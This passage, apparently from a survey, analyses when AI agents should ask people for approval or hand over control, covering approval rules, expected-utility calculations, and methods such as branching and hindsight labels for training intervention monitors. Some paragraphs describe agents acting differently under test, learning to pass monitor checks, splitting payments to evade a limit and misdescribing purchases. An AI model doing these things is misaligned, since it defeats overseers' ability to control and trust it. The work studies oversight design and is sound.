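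A framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. An overseer can specify most of these before the run, but a monitor has to recognize outlier behaviour while the agent is working. That again requires a score and a threshold, and has the same problems.

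Products apply this idea in different ways. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch when it is on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject individual tool calls. Editing is useful when a call is right except for one detail, such as the date of a booking.

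Bengio and colleagues would let developers relax the list's approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Their report documents agreement about good practice but doesn't compare the results of mandatory approval with those of a calculation made during the run.

European law mostly requires that people be able to intervene. For high-risk AI systems, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to interrupt the system, override its output, understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action.

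The EU AI Act includes one fixed check. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, the organization using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's explanation, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

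These duties don't apply yet. Under the amending regulation, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

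The two-person check implies a judgment about how much worse it is to act on a wrong match than to miss a right one, even though the law contains no numbers. Suppose a system produces 100 matches, of which 10 are wrong. Each reviewer accepts 10% of the wrong matches and rejects 5% of the right ones. One reviewer would let through 1 wrong match and 85.5 right ones. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would let through 0.1 wrong matches and about 81.2 right ones. The second reviewer therefore prevents 0.9 false identifications but loses about 4.3 correct ones. Leaving aside the value of her time, she is worth adding only if acting on a wrong match does more than 4.75 times as much harm as missing a right one. If the same blurred photographs mislead both reviewers, she adds no protection.

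### The case for a fixed rule

The strongest arguments for mandatory approval are about how reliable the estimates in an expected-utility calculation would be, and what people are owed regardless of those estimates.

One argument for fixing the checks in advance is that some losses are irreversible. The programmer can fix a badly formatted document later, and the agent learns something about her preferences, but she can't undo the mistake if the coding agent deletes the only copy of someone's results. An overseer who underestimates the danger of an irreversible action may not get a chance to correct her estimate.

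This argument applies only while the action is irreversible, and engineers can sometimes make it reversible. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals for rollback mechanisms and for grouping an agent's actions so a person can undo them together. If the agent in the earlier example moved the folder to a recycle bin instead of deleting it, the harm from a mistake might fall from 3 to 0.1. With the same 20% chance of a mistake, a perfect answer would be worth only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, less than the 0.05 lost by asking, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

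A second argument is that the worst events are often too rare to appear in the data. Suppose that a harmful deletion would do 1,000 units of damage, and that asking the user first loses 0.05 units. If the user always answers correctly, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 20,000. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating success rates in a standard way, by starting with assumed counts of successes and failures and adding each new result. If the overseer starts with one of each and then sees n harmless deletions, she estimates the chance of harm as 1/(n + 2). After 300 harmless deletions, her estimate is 1 in 302, so the agent should still ask. It should keep asking until she has seen almost 20,000.

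The calculation and the rule agree here for a very long time, but only because the overseer started with a cautious estimate. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using benchmark results as the starting point. A coding benchmark might supply tens of thousands of harmless deletions in a day because its folders contain nothing irreplaceable. An overseer who counted them would stop asking before the agent had touched any folder that mattered.

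The agent may also influence the estimates. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy. They also warn that training a system against a monitor's output can make the monitor less reliable, because the system can learn to pass the monitor's checks without behaving better. An agent that behaves well in tests and worse elsewhere would get a low failure estimate, and a rule based on that estimate would then reduce its supervision. A rule that every payment requires approval keeps the check in place even when the agent has a good test record.

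The rule has to be outside the agent's control for this to work. An agent told to ask before doing anything risky still decides what is risky, but payment software can block every charge until the user approves it, whatever the agent thinks. Bengio and colleagues cite guidance from Singapore that critical safeguards should run on a part of the system the agent can't tamper with. Even then, an agent could get around a $500 limit by making two payments of $300 unless the software also tracked the total. It could also describe a purchase misleadingly, so the approval screen should take the amount and the recipient from the payment itself.

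Fixing the checks in advance also makes it easier to hold people accountable. When an agent can resume only after an explicit, recorded decision, an investigator can see who allowed a payment and what that person saw. She can also check whether the company followed its rule by looking for payments without approvals. It is much harder to check whether the company was right to put the risk of one payment at 0.1%, since a single bad outcome is compatible with that estimate. But a record doesn't show that anyone thought about the decision. The user in the earlier example who approves every deletion would leave perfect records, although her answers have no value.

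### Is a rule just a very large cost?

A defender of expected utility can reply that none of this requires a separate principle. If a wrong payment would be terrible, the overseer should assign it a very low utility, and asking first will then have the higher expected utility. This worked in the five-step example, where a loss equal to 15 seconds of delay was enough to justify a check before payment.

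The reply works when the loss is large, the estimates are sound and the person's answers are reliable. If a harmful deletion does damage K and the chance of harm is r, a perfect answer is worth r × K when the agent would otherwise go ahead. If K = 1,000 and asking reduces utility by 0.05, the agent should ask at r = 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The overseer doesn't need to know which of these probabilities is right, and she loses nothing by requiring approval every time.

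A large K doesn't protect the overseer from a bad estimate of r, though. Suppose the estimate based on the agent's record is 1 in 100,000, but r is really 1 in 1,000. Asking then appears to be worth 0.01, so the agent goes ahead without asking. Asking would really have been worth 1, so skipping it loses 0.95 after subtracting the 0.05 for the question. Raising K helps only until the estimate falls again. To reproduce the mandatory approval rule, the overseer also has to set a minimum for r that no evidence can lower. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000, asking is always worth at least 0.1, so the agent always asks. Mandatory approval in this case reflects both her judgment about the damage and a limit on how far she trusts the evidence.

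A very large cost can also be stricter than the rule. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, K is 1,000 and the deletion is 80% likely to be safe. Following her answer is worth

0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = −19.28,

so the agent should leave the folder alone whatever she says. A rule that requires only her approval would let the deletion go ahead if she approved it. Someone who really believes in a loss of 1,000 should want a second reviewer, a backup or a ban.

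Treating the loss of the data as infinitely bad doesn't help. Asking carries some chance that the user will approve a harmful deletion by mistake, and leaving the folder alone carries some chance that the disk will fail. Every option therefore has an expected utility of minus infinity, which gives no way to rank them.

A simpler way to put mandatory approval into the utilities is to penalize acting without permission, even when the action turns out well. If the user always answers correctly and asking lowers utility by 0.05, any penalty above 0.05 makes asking better than deleting without approval, whatever the chance of harm. If she is wrong 10% of the time, a penalty of 0.15 is enough. The penalty can be small because it applies every time the agent skips the question, whereas bad deletions are rare.

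This reproduces the rule exactly but no longer explains why the rule is good. The overseer has decided that permission is required and then chosen a number that produces that result. Her reason may be that the credit card is hers, whatever the predicted harm. An agent that charges the card without asking has exceeded its authority, even if it was 99.9% sure she would agree and was right. Treating this as a penalty of 0.15 suggests that a good enough bargain would justify not asking, which she may not accept.

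Even if approval is a right, the owner of the card can choose to let small charges through. Expected utility can help her set that rule in advance, so that she doesn't have to recalculate during every run. Suppose that a coding agent deletes 1,000 folders a month, one of which contains irreplaceable work, and that asking the user about all of them reduces utility by 50 units. Asking is worthwhile if the lost work is worth 1,000 units, but not if it is worth 3. Asking 1,000 times a month may also make the user's answers worse. Bengio and colleagues note that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity warn of approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and stop reading them. If the agent created 980 of the folders during its own runs, the overseer could require approval only for the other 20. The requests would then reduce utility by 1 unit instead of 50, and the user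 would still be asked about the folder with the irreplaceable work.

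## Estimating the gain from data

The worked examples so far assumed that the programmer knew how often she would succeed if she took over. In practice, someone has to estimate both that and how well the agent would do if it continued. Records of past runs contain only one of these two results for each prefix, depending on whether she took over. If she did, for example, the records don't show whether the agent would have recovered.

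### What a log leaves out

Liu and colleagues point out that we can't tell from a successful run whether another action would have done as well at lower cost, or from a failed run which action would have prevented the failure.

An obvious way around this is to compare runs in which someone intervened with runs in which nobody did. The comparison can be badly wrong, because people choose when to intervene. Suppose that a coding agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the programmer takes over 10 of the easy tasks and 90 of the hard ones:

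| | Agent continues | Programmer takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 81 of 90 succeed (90%) | 10 of 10 succeed (100%) |
| Hard tasks | 1 of 10 succeeds (10%) | 36 of 90 succeed (40%) |
| All tasks | 82 of 100 succeed (82%) | 46 of 100 succeed (46%) |

Taking over helps with both kinds of task. Under the usual payoffs, with a cost of 0.05, the gain is 0.15 on an easy task and 0.55 on a hard one. But someone who looked only at the bottom row would calculate a gain of −0.77 and conclude that the programmer should stop taking over.

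Real users intervene mostly when things are going badly. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants stepped in when the agent made a mistake or got stuck in a loop, and sometimes took over early to avoid an error they couldn't undo. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, a user asked for a change to a README file. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request.

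### When a log is enough

A log can still identify the gain if three assumptions hold. It must record everything that affected both the decision to intervene and the result. Each action must sometimes have occurred at the kind of prefix in question. And "intervention" must mean the same thing throughout, since a log that puts one-line hints and complete takeovers under the same heading can only give a mixture of their effects. The expected gain at a prefix h is then

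E[U | h, intervened] − E[U | h, continued],

where U is the utility of the run. In the table, this means comparing the two columns within each row, which gives the right answer for both kinds of task. If the programmer had taken over all 100 hard tasks, there would be nothing to compare them with.

The assumption about what the log records is the hardest to defend. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that it may rarely hold when human decision-makers produced the data, as in electronic health records. A doctor may choose a treatment because of something she noticed about the patient but never wrote down. Similarly, the programmer may take over the hard tasks that involve modules she wrote herself. Her 40% success rate would then overstate how well she would do on the other hard tasks, and no one could tell this from the log.

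Medical records often contain the expert's decisions but not the results the machine would have produced. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) uses past data to estimate whether handing a case to the expert now leads to a better long-term outcome than waiting one more step. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the records capture what the experts were responding to.

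A system that learns while it operates can create gaps in its own data. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a language model that sends some cases to busy human experts and learns from their answers. The answers arrive late, and only for the cases it sent. If a few early answers make the model look reliable on some type of question, the system may stop sending that type to the experts and never find out that it misjudged the model.

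When interventions are assigned at random, the estimated gain isn't biased by who chose to intervene and why. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes a program at Meta that watches coding agents and adds guidance when it detects trouble, such as a loop or an ignored instruction. The program was turned on for a random half of live traffic for 15 days. Another language model judged that the agent had recovered in 91% of the 5,194 treated runs with a single correction. That figure doesn't measure the gain, because some of those agents would have recovered without help. Compared with the untreated half, the program significantly reduced failed tool calls, the amount of text the agents processed, and the number of times engineers had to step in.

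This kind of test measures the average effect of the whole program. To learn at which prefixes intervening helps, the overseer would have to randomize whether to intervene at each prefix and train a predictor on the results, which takes a lot of data. If success is worth +1, failure is worth −1, and both are about equally common, she needs 800 runs with the intervention and 800 without to estimate a single average gain to within a standard error of 0.05.

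### Branching

Zhang and colleagues fill in the missing results by running the alternatives. Their method, *branching*, works in environments that developers can restart and replay:

1. Let the agent attempt a set of tasks without help, and record every step.
2. Choose prefixes at which an overseer might intervene. The main ALFWorld experiments use two per task.
3. Restart the task, replay the agent up to the chosen prefix, and compare the replay with the original at every step. If they differ, discard the replay.
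4. Run every available action from that prefix. In ALFWorld, the agent continues in one branch and an expert planner takes over in another. Quitting is worth zero by definition, so it needs no run.
5. Record the utility of each branch, with costs taken off.
6. Train a predictor on those utilities, using only information that was available at the prefix.

Suppose a coding agent fails when it continues from a prefix, but a helper who takes over from the same prefix succeeds. The utilities are −1 for continuing, 0.95 for a handoff and 0 for quitting. The regret is therefore 1.95 for continuing, 0 for a handoff and 0.95 for quitting. An ordinary log would have contained only one of the three utilities.

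The ALFWorld predictor uses 26 numbers to describe the prefix, including the number of steps so far, the length of the latest observation, the type of chore, whether the game's latest message was that nothing happened, and the agent's stated confidence. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turns these into an estimated utility for each action. Zhang and colleagues put all the prefixes from a run in either the training set or the test set, and no test task in the main suite appeared in the training data. Otherwise, the predictor could have scored well by memorizing how particular tasks turned out.

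Once in use, the controller reads the prefix and picks an action in 1.4 milliseconds, without branching. In ALFWorld, controllers trained on these utilities lost much less utility than controllers trained to predict failure.

Small errors in how developers score the branches can ruin the data. Liu and colleagues also tried branching on tau-squared-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and cut each branch off after a fixed number of turns to save time. The benchmark gives zero to any conversation that hasn't ended naturally. A handoff ends the conversation, so it was the only action that could score above zero, and the trained controller chose it at all 6,771 test decisions. Liu and colleagues concluded that the result reflected their scoring and was not evidence about the controller. To fix the scoring, they would have to let every branch run to its natural end or grade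 the unfinished work directly.

### What branching costs

On 100 ALFWorld prefixes, running both the continuation and the handoff took 2.08 times as long as running the continuation alone, and on ScienceWorld it took 2.04 times as long. These figures exclude the time needed to reach the prefix, which can be longer still. In a second set of ALFWorld experiments, Zhang and colleagues branched at steps 0, 4, 8, 11, 15 and 19 of each 20-step run. If every replay starts from the beginning, reaching those six prefixes takes 57 steps, nearly three times the length of the original run. Collecting each batch of about 300 prefixes took 4 to 17 hours, mostly because of the replays. Liu and colleagues copied the environment's saved state, which avoids replays where the software supports copying.

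Each additional intervention needs another branch at every prefix. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could skip some of these branches in a version of ALFWorld with four actions: continuing, having the same model make a new plan, handing off to GPT-5.4, and quitting. Running both the new plan and the handoff at all 240 training prefixes would take 480 extra branches. They ran a few branches, trained the predictor, and then ran the twelve on which its decision trees disagreed most, repeating this until they reached a limit.

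The benefit here is the reduction in regret compared with a failure-triggered rule, and the table shows how much of it remained:

| Extra branches run | Benefit kept, branches chosen by disagreement | Benefit kept, branches spread uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (10%) | 76% | 61% |
| 120 (25%) | 92% | 79% |
| 480 (100%) | 100% | 100% |

A quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the benefit, but the total number of branches falls only by half, from 720 to 360, because every prefix still needs its continuation. The failure-triggered rule couldn't ask for a new plan, so part of the benefit may come from having another action to choose from. Zhang and colleagues tested this only in ALFWorld, and a task with more varied failures might need more branches.

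### Running the same branch again

Zhang and colleagues ran each branch once, so a label could depend on luck. To check, they ran the continuation and the handoff five more times from each of 72 ALFWorld and 72 ScienceWorld test prefixes. The action with the best average result differed from the original label at 3 of the ALFWorld prefixes (4.2%) and 6 of the ScienceWorld prefixes (8.3%). Most of these were near ties, where choosing the wrong action lowers expected utility only slightly.

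Those figures may not carry over to less predictable settings. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling for their tool-using tasks, the best action changed at 345 of 725 prefixes. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that a model on a shared server can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, because the rounding of numbers depends on how many requests the server processes together. Shah's software therefore runs each alternative many times, reports the range of outcomes, and measures how often a replay matches the original.

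Rerunning the agent without intervention also gives a baseline. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its attempts at every task. If it attempts each task twice, a quarter of the tasks will go from failure to success and another quarter from success to failure. A useless correction in the second attempt would therefore appear to have rescued a quarter of the tasks and ruined another quarter.

Vasudev and colleagues compared whole runs with and without intervention, using Qwen-3-8B to answer HotPotQA questions. Intervention was followed by 7 rescues and 11 disruptions. If rescues and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 48% of the time, so these 18 changes alone are weak evidence that intervention did harm.

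Running each action only once also makes the best action look better than it is. Suppose that continuing and handing off each have an even chance of ending in +1 or −1. Both have an expected utility of zero, but if a developer runs each once and records the better result, that result averages +0.5. A controller will seem to lose utility compared with that average, even if no controller could have done better. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on differences between controllers tested on the same branches, where the exaggeration cancels out.

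### The more frequent winner can be the worse choice

More reruns help only if the developer averages the utilities. Take the folder deletion again, worth +1 if it is safe and −3 if it isn't, with a 60% chance of being safe. If the agent is going to leave the folder alone, which is worth zero, redirecting it to delete the folder turns out better 60% of the time, but the expected gain is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6.

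The overseer should leave the agent alone. If a developer branches once from each of many such prefixes and labels each with the action that did better, 60% of the labels will be "redirect." A classifier trained to predict the most likely label will then predict "redirect" for every one of them.

Suppose the developer runs both actions five times from each prefix. If she labels the prefix with the action that wins more often, she will be wrong 68% of the time, which is worse than with one run. If she instead chooses the label by averaging the five differences in utility, she will be wrong 34% of the time. With enough further runs, the action that wins more often is almost always the wrong one, while averaging almost always identifies the right one.

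The way a developer trains a predictor can introduce the same mistake even when the data contain the full utilities. Liu and colleagues trained their controller partly with a ranking loss. If D is the observed difference in utility between two actions and d is the predicted difference, the loss is

max(0, |D| − sign(D) × d).

The loss is zero if the prediction favours the right action by at least the observed margin. In the folder example, the average loss for any d between −3 and 1 is

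0.6 × (1 − d) + 0.4 × (3 + d) = 1.8 − 0.2d.

This is smallest at d = 1, so training pushes the predicted gain toward +1 even though the true expected gain is −0.6. The average squared error, where each error is (D − d)², is smallest at the correct value, d = −0.6.

Liu and colleagues prove that their ranking loss favours whichever sign of the gain occurs more often. In their example, an action gains 0.9 with probability 0.11 and loses 0.1 otherwise. Its expected gain is 0.01, so it is worth taking, but the ranking loss places it below the alternative. In practice, they added the ranking loss to squared error, which improved the controller's choices on held-out tasks by an average of 0.03. On those tasks, the more frequent sign may usually match the sign of the average gain. The two are most likely to differ when an intervention usually helps a little and occasionally does great harm.

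### Labels from hindsight

Developers can't branch from a recorded session if the original files, accounts or software are no longer available. They can instead ask someone who knows how the session ended to judge whether an intervention would have helped. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) used this approach to train HiSentinel, a small model that checks each action a coding agent proposes before it runs. HiSentinel can allow the action, redirect the agent with a suggestion, or pause the run to ask a person for information or permission.

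The training and test data consist of 6,923 decision points from recorded coding sessions. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received the task, the history, the proposed action and the record of what happened next. It had to judge whether intervening would have made eventual success more likely than letting the agent continue. Under its instructions, a clumsy action was not enough to justify intervening, especially if the agent was already correcting it.

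Human reviewers then checked 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 570, or 25.3%. In most of the rejected cases, the agent could have recovered, had already begun to, or didn't yet need the information that would have been requested during the pause. The audit focused on unnecessary interventions, so it was less likely to catch points where GPT-5.5 should have recommended one but didn't.

Zhao and colleagues used two models in training. The *teacher*, with 30 billion parameters, is shown how the run continued and predicts whether someone should have intervened. The *student*, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, is shown only the task, the prefix and the proposed action. It learns from the labels. It also learns to match the teacher's probabilities, but only when the teacher is right and seeing the continuation raised the probability it gave the right answer. Only the student is used after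 training.

Recorded runs contained few natural examples of when to pause. Zhao and colleagues therefore found sessions in which an agent had asked its user a necessary question. They removed the question and the answer, and labelled the point just before the question as a pause.

Zhao and colleagues describe each label as "a hindsight-informed judgment rather than a measured difference." The record contains only one continuation, so the reviewer has to guess how the agent would have responded to advice. Knowing how that continuation ended can also distort the judgment. Suppose an agent has two equally promising ways to fix a bug and picks one that fails. A reviewer who knows this may label the choice a mistake, even though redirecting the agent at the time was as likely to hurt as to help. A label of "redirect" also doesn't record how much utility is at stake, so a small improvement and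 the prevention of a disaster get the same label.

HiSentinel nevertheless improved results when agents worked with it. The larger student's results were:

| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified Mini, alone | With HiSentinel | Ask or Assume, alone | With HiSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

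SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks, and Zhao and colleagues used 100 tasks from Ask or Assume, which withholds details that the agent needs.

The task counts are small. For Qwen3-Coder, the improvement from 30% to 44% means 22 solved tasks instead of 15, with eight rescues and one new failure. If rescues and failures were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But when Zhao and colleagues reused stored calculations to save time, small numerical differences changed some of HiSentinel's decisions. The agent then solved only 18 tasks, so more than half of the improvement disappeared after a change that wasn't meant to affect the decisions.

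Zhao and colleagues also rated the 242 interventions behind the 44% result, using only what was known before each one. They rated 109 as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. These ratings are judgments too, and most of the interventions rated beneficial didn't turn a failed task into a successful one. Developers can often restore the files and software for a coding benchmark, so they could test such judgments directly by branching from a sample of the labelled prefixes and comparing the labels with the measured gains.

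### When the responder is a person

The programmer can't take over the same prefix five times as if she had never seen it. She remembers what she tried, and if she has watched the agent fail in one branch, she knows more when she starts the next. Several programmers could each take one branch, but the results would then also depend on who got which branch.

Developers therefore use software in place of the person. In HiSentinel's tests, a language model with the complete task description answered the agent's questions. It could give only the minimum information each question required, and had to decline if the answer wasn't in the description. Like Suri and colleagues' simulated user, it was given the intended task in advance, so the measured gains probably overstate what a real person would contribute.

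A real user's recorded replies may stop making sense once the agent does something different from what it did in the recording. For example, if she complained that the agent had committed its code too early, that complaint doesn't apply in a branch where the agent waited. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) deals with this by using the recording to work out what the user wanted, what she would accept, and what led her to make each request. After every turn by the new agent, a simulated user checks the agent's work against this list and decides what to say.

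Kim and colleagues tested the method on 89 recorded sessions. A language model rated the similarity of the simulated replies to the real ones at 53 out of 100 on average, and at 45 when the simulator had to write three replies in a row. They also compared an agent that repeated actions the user had objected to with one that avoided them. With this simulator, the agent that avoided those actions did better in 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With three other simulators, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. One of the three was limited to the user's recorded messages, and in 96% of its replays it at least once passively accepted the agent's work or told the agent to continue.

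The new simulator still made errors that would affect an estimate of the gain. In 33% of replays, it asked for something earlier than the real user had, and in 52% it asked for work the real user never requested. If the simulated user states a requirement before the agent makes the mistake that prompted the real user to state it, continuing without asking a question looks safer than it would be with the real user. Unnecessary requests make continuing look riskier when they use up time or lead the agent to break something that worked.

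### When the action is real

Branching also requires restoring the environment to its earlier state, and a transcript of the run isn't enough to do that. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on such comparisons. Shah's demonstrations therefore use imitation tools and leave out real tools with side effects.

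The trip agent could practise on a copy of a booking site that charges no money. Branching there would show how often the agent chooses the wrong date and how often asking the user first prevents that mistake. The developer would have to estimate separately how often the last room on the real site sells while the agent waits for an answer, perhaps from records of how quickly rooms sell.

A randomized test on real actions exposes people to the harm it measures. The earlier agent deletes 1,000 folders a month, one of which holds irreplaceable work. To estimate the value of asking the user first, the overseer could let the agent skip the question for 10 random deletions a month. If the work is worth 1,000 units and asking always saves it, the test saves 0.5 units of the user's time a month but causes an average of 10 units of damage. On average, the test would run for more than eight years before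 its first harmful deletion.

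## Whether a failure score carries enough information

A prefix may contain thousands of words of commands, web pages and error messages, which a failure score reduces to one number. Branching shows developers what each action achieved from the same prefix, so they can measure what this reduction loses.

### When a summary is enough

A *summary*, written g(h), is anything computed from the prefix, such as a failure score, a list of features or the whole prefix. Zhang and colleagues call a summary *sufficient* if some rule that uses only g(h) picks a best action with probability 1. If the only choice is between intervening and continuing, a sufficient summary has to determine whether the expected gain is positive or negative. Where the gain is zero, either choice will do.

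A summary as short as the label "continue," "hand over" or "quit" is sufficient if the label is always right. A failure score may not be sufficient, even if it is perfectly accurate. The score is 82% in both cases A and B from earlier, but the programmer should take over in case A and quit in case B, because in case B the agent has overwritten the data file she would need.

The utility lost by using the summary is

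Gap(g) = E[max_a Q_a(h)] − E[max_a E(Q_a(h) | g(h))].

The overseer chooses after reading the prefix in the first term and after reading only the summary in the second. If cases A and B are equally likely, reading the prefix lets her take over in A, which yields 0.75, and quit in B, which yields zero, for an average of 0.375. With only the score, her best option is to take over in both, which yields an average of 0.05. The gap is 0.375 − 0.05 = 0.325.

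This is Howard's value of information for someone who has the score and could also read the rest of the prefix. If reading the log reduced utility by 0.05, she should still read it. A more accurate score wouldn't help her, because 82% is already correct for both cases.

The gap depends on the mix of cases. If 90% of the prefixes with this score were like A, she would take over every time, and the gap would be only 0.065. The gap is largest, about 0.35, when 46% are like A. The gap also depends on which actions are available. If she couldn't quit, the gap for an even mix would fall to 0.005, because taking over in case B is worth almost the same as continuing.

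Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound that doesn't require knowing every Q. Suppose two groups of prefixes share a score but have different best actions, and each best action beats every alternative by at least γ. The gap among the prefixes with that score is then at least γ times the smaller group's share. In an even mix of A and B, γ is 0.64 and the share is one half, so the bound is 0.32, just below the true value.

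How often a failure score leads to the wrong action is a poor guide to how much utility is lost. In a simulation of 50,000 prefixes, Zhang and colleagues found that the best rule based on the failure score led to something other than the best action 18.1% of the time, but lost an average of only 0.038 in utility.

### What recalibration can change

Suppose a rule intervenes at a prefix h when g(h) > t, and a developer replaces the score g with T(g), where T is continuous and strictly increasing. Because T preserves order, T(g(h)) > T(t) exactly when g(h) > t. The new rule with threshold T(t) therefore intervenes at the same prefixes as the old rule with threshold t.

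Conversely, every threshold rule on the new score is also available with the old one. Let s be any threshold on the new score. If s = T(t) for some t, the rule is the same as the old one with threshold t. If s is above every value of T, the person never intervenes, and if s is below every value, the person always does. The old score allows both of those rules too. The two scores therefore allow the same threshold rules, so the best rule has the same expected utility with either score. With several thresholds and a fixed order of actions, the same argument applies to each threshold.

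Vasudev and colleagues, for example, applied temperature scaling to their critic. For agents built on GLM-4.7, they divided the critic's raw output by 8.81 and kept the threshold at 0.6. Interventions fell from 2.50 to 0.73 per task. A corrected score of 0.6 corresponds to an original score of about 0.97, so raising the threshold on the original score to about 0.97 would have had the same effect.

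Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the ALFWorld agents' stated confidence with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the score. The calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but no decisions improved, and regret stayed at 0.318. Even before scaling, the stated confidence led to better decisions than their learned failure score, which had an initial calibration error of only 0.060 but a regret of 0.358.

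Recalibration can also do harm if the function it uses isn't strictly increasing. Isotonic regression fits a step function, so it gives some different scores the same value. This raised the failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462.

The proof doesn't cover corrections that use other information about the prefix. For example, a developer could lower the score whenever the agent has overwritten a file, which might separate B from A. But the corrected score would no longer be the probability of failure.

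### Training on the results of interventions

To find out how much the choice of label matters, Zhang and colleagues kept everything else about the monitor the same. In 26 ALFWorld runs, they used the same 26 features of the prefix, the same kind of random forest and the same method of choosing two thresholds. They changed only what the forest learned to predict. They repeated the comparison in eight further runs, with six prefixes spread over each episode. The table gives the average regret:

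| What the forest predicts | Main experiment | Six prefixes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether a handoff succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Gain from a handoff | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of a handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utility of continuing and utility of a handoff, separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Changing the label from failure to the utility of a handoff reduced regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The 95% interval for the reduction ran from 0.340 to 0.501. (The last row needs a different decision rule, since it has two numbers to compare.)

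Predicting the gain from handing over instead of continuing worked less well than predicting the utility of a handoff, because the gain alone doesn't show when the overseer should quit. Suppose continuing is worth −1 and a handoff −0.1 at one prefix, while at another continuing is worth −0.1 and a handoff 0.8. The gain is 0.9 at both, but the overseer should quit at the first, where continuing and handing over both have negative utility, and hand over at the second.

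The predicted utility of a handoff worked well on its own partly because the helper was an expert planner. If the planner couldn't finish from a prefix, the agent would probably fail there too, so a low prediction was a good reason to quit. The penalty for a handoff was also only 0.05, so handing over a run that the agent would have finished did little harm. In the experiment with six prefixes per episode, a handoff was the best action at 78% of prefixes. Handing over every time had a regret of 0.263, slightly lower than the 0.286 of the usual failure-triggered rule.

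The results changed with a worse helper. When the planner stopped after two steps, regret was 0.232 for the failure label, 0.316 for the utility of a handoff and 0.106 for both utilities together. When it stopped after three, the failure label again had lower regret, on average, than any one number about the handoff. These tests had only six runs each, with 16 test prefixes per run, so the individual figures are rough. They still fit the theory, which requires a comparison between continuing and the alternatives, because one number about the helper can replace that comparison only in some settings.

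Part of the failure label's high regret came from badly chosen thresholds. Each run in the main experiment had only 4 to 20 prefixes for choosing them. When Zhang and colleagues used the test results themselves to choose the thresholds and the order of the actions, the failure score's regret fell from 0.506 to 0.275. Test results wouldn't be available for this in practice, but the improvement suggests that missing information accounts for much less of the loss than the drop from 0.513 to 0.094 implies. Even then, the failure score did worse than a single number trained on the results of handoffs, which had a regret of 0.229 with thresholds chosen in the normal way.

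No threshold on the failure score could have separated the prefixes where a handoff was best from those where quitting was best, because the two kinds were mixed all along the scale. Among prefixes with a score above 0.7, a handoff was best for 46% and quitting for 48%.

### A live test with a stronger model

The planner has access to the workings of the game, which no real helper would have. In their live test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the helper instead. The full results were:

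| Rule | Success | Failure | Quit | Handoff | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24% | 76% | 0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | −0.391 |
| Failure-triggered | 37% | 36% | 27% | 48% | −0.146 |
| Trained on results of interventions | 45% | 27% | 28% | 35% | 0.020 |
| Quit after one step | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.010 |

The controller trained on interventions beat the failure-triggered rule by 0.166 in average utility (95% interval 0.153 to 0.176) and did better in all six runs. Almost all of the difference came from more successes and fewer failures. Fewer handoffs contributed less than 0.01.

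As the last row shows, quitting after one step on every task would have been worth −0.010, which is better than the failure-triggered rule and only 0.030 worse than the best controller. For agents this weak, at these payoffs, knowing when to quit matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the gain came from better decisions about quitting and how much from better handoffs. A controller that only chose between continuing and quitting would help separate the two, but they didn't train one.

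The live test also changed both the label and the inputs, since the failure-triggered rule used one score and the other controller used all 26 features. The comparison that changed only the label used the planner as the helper.

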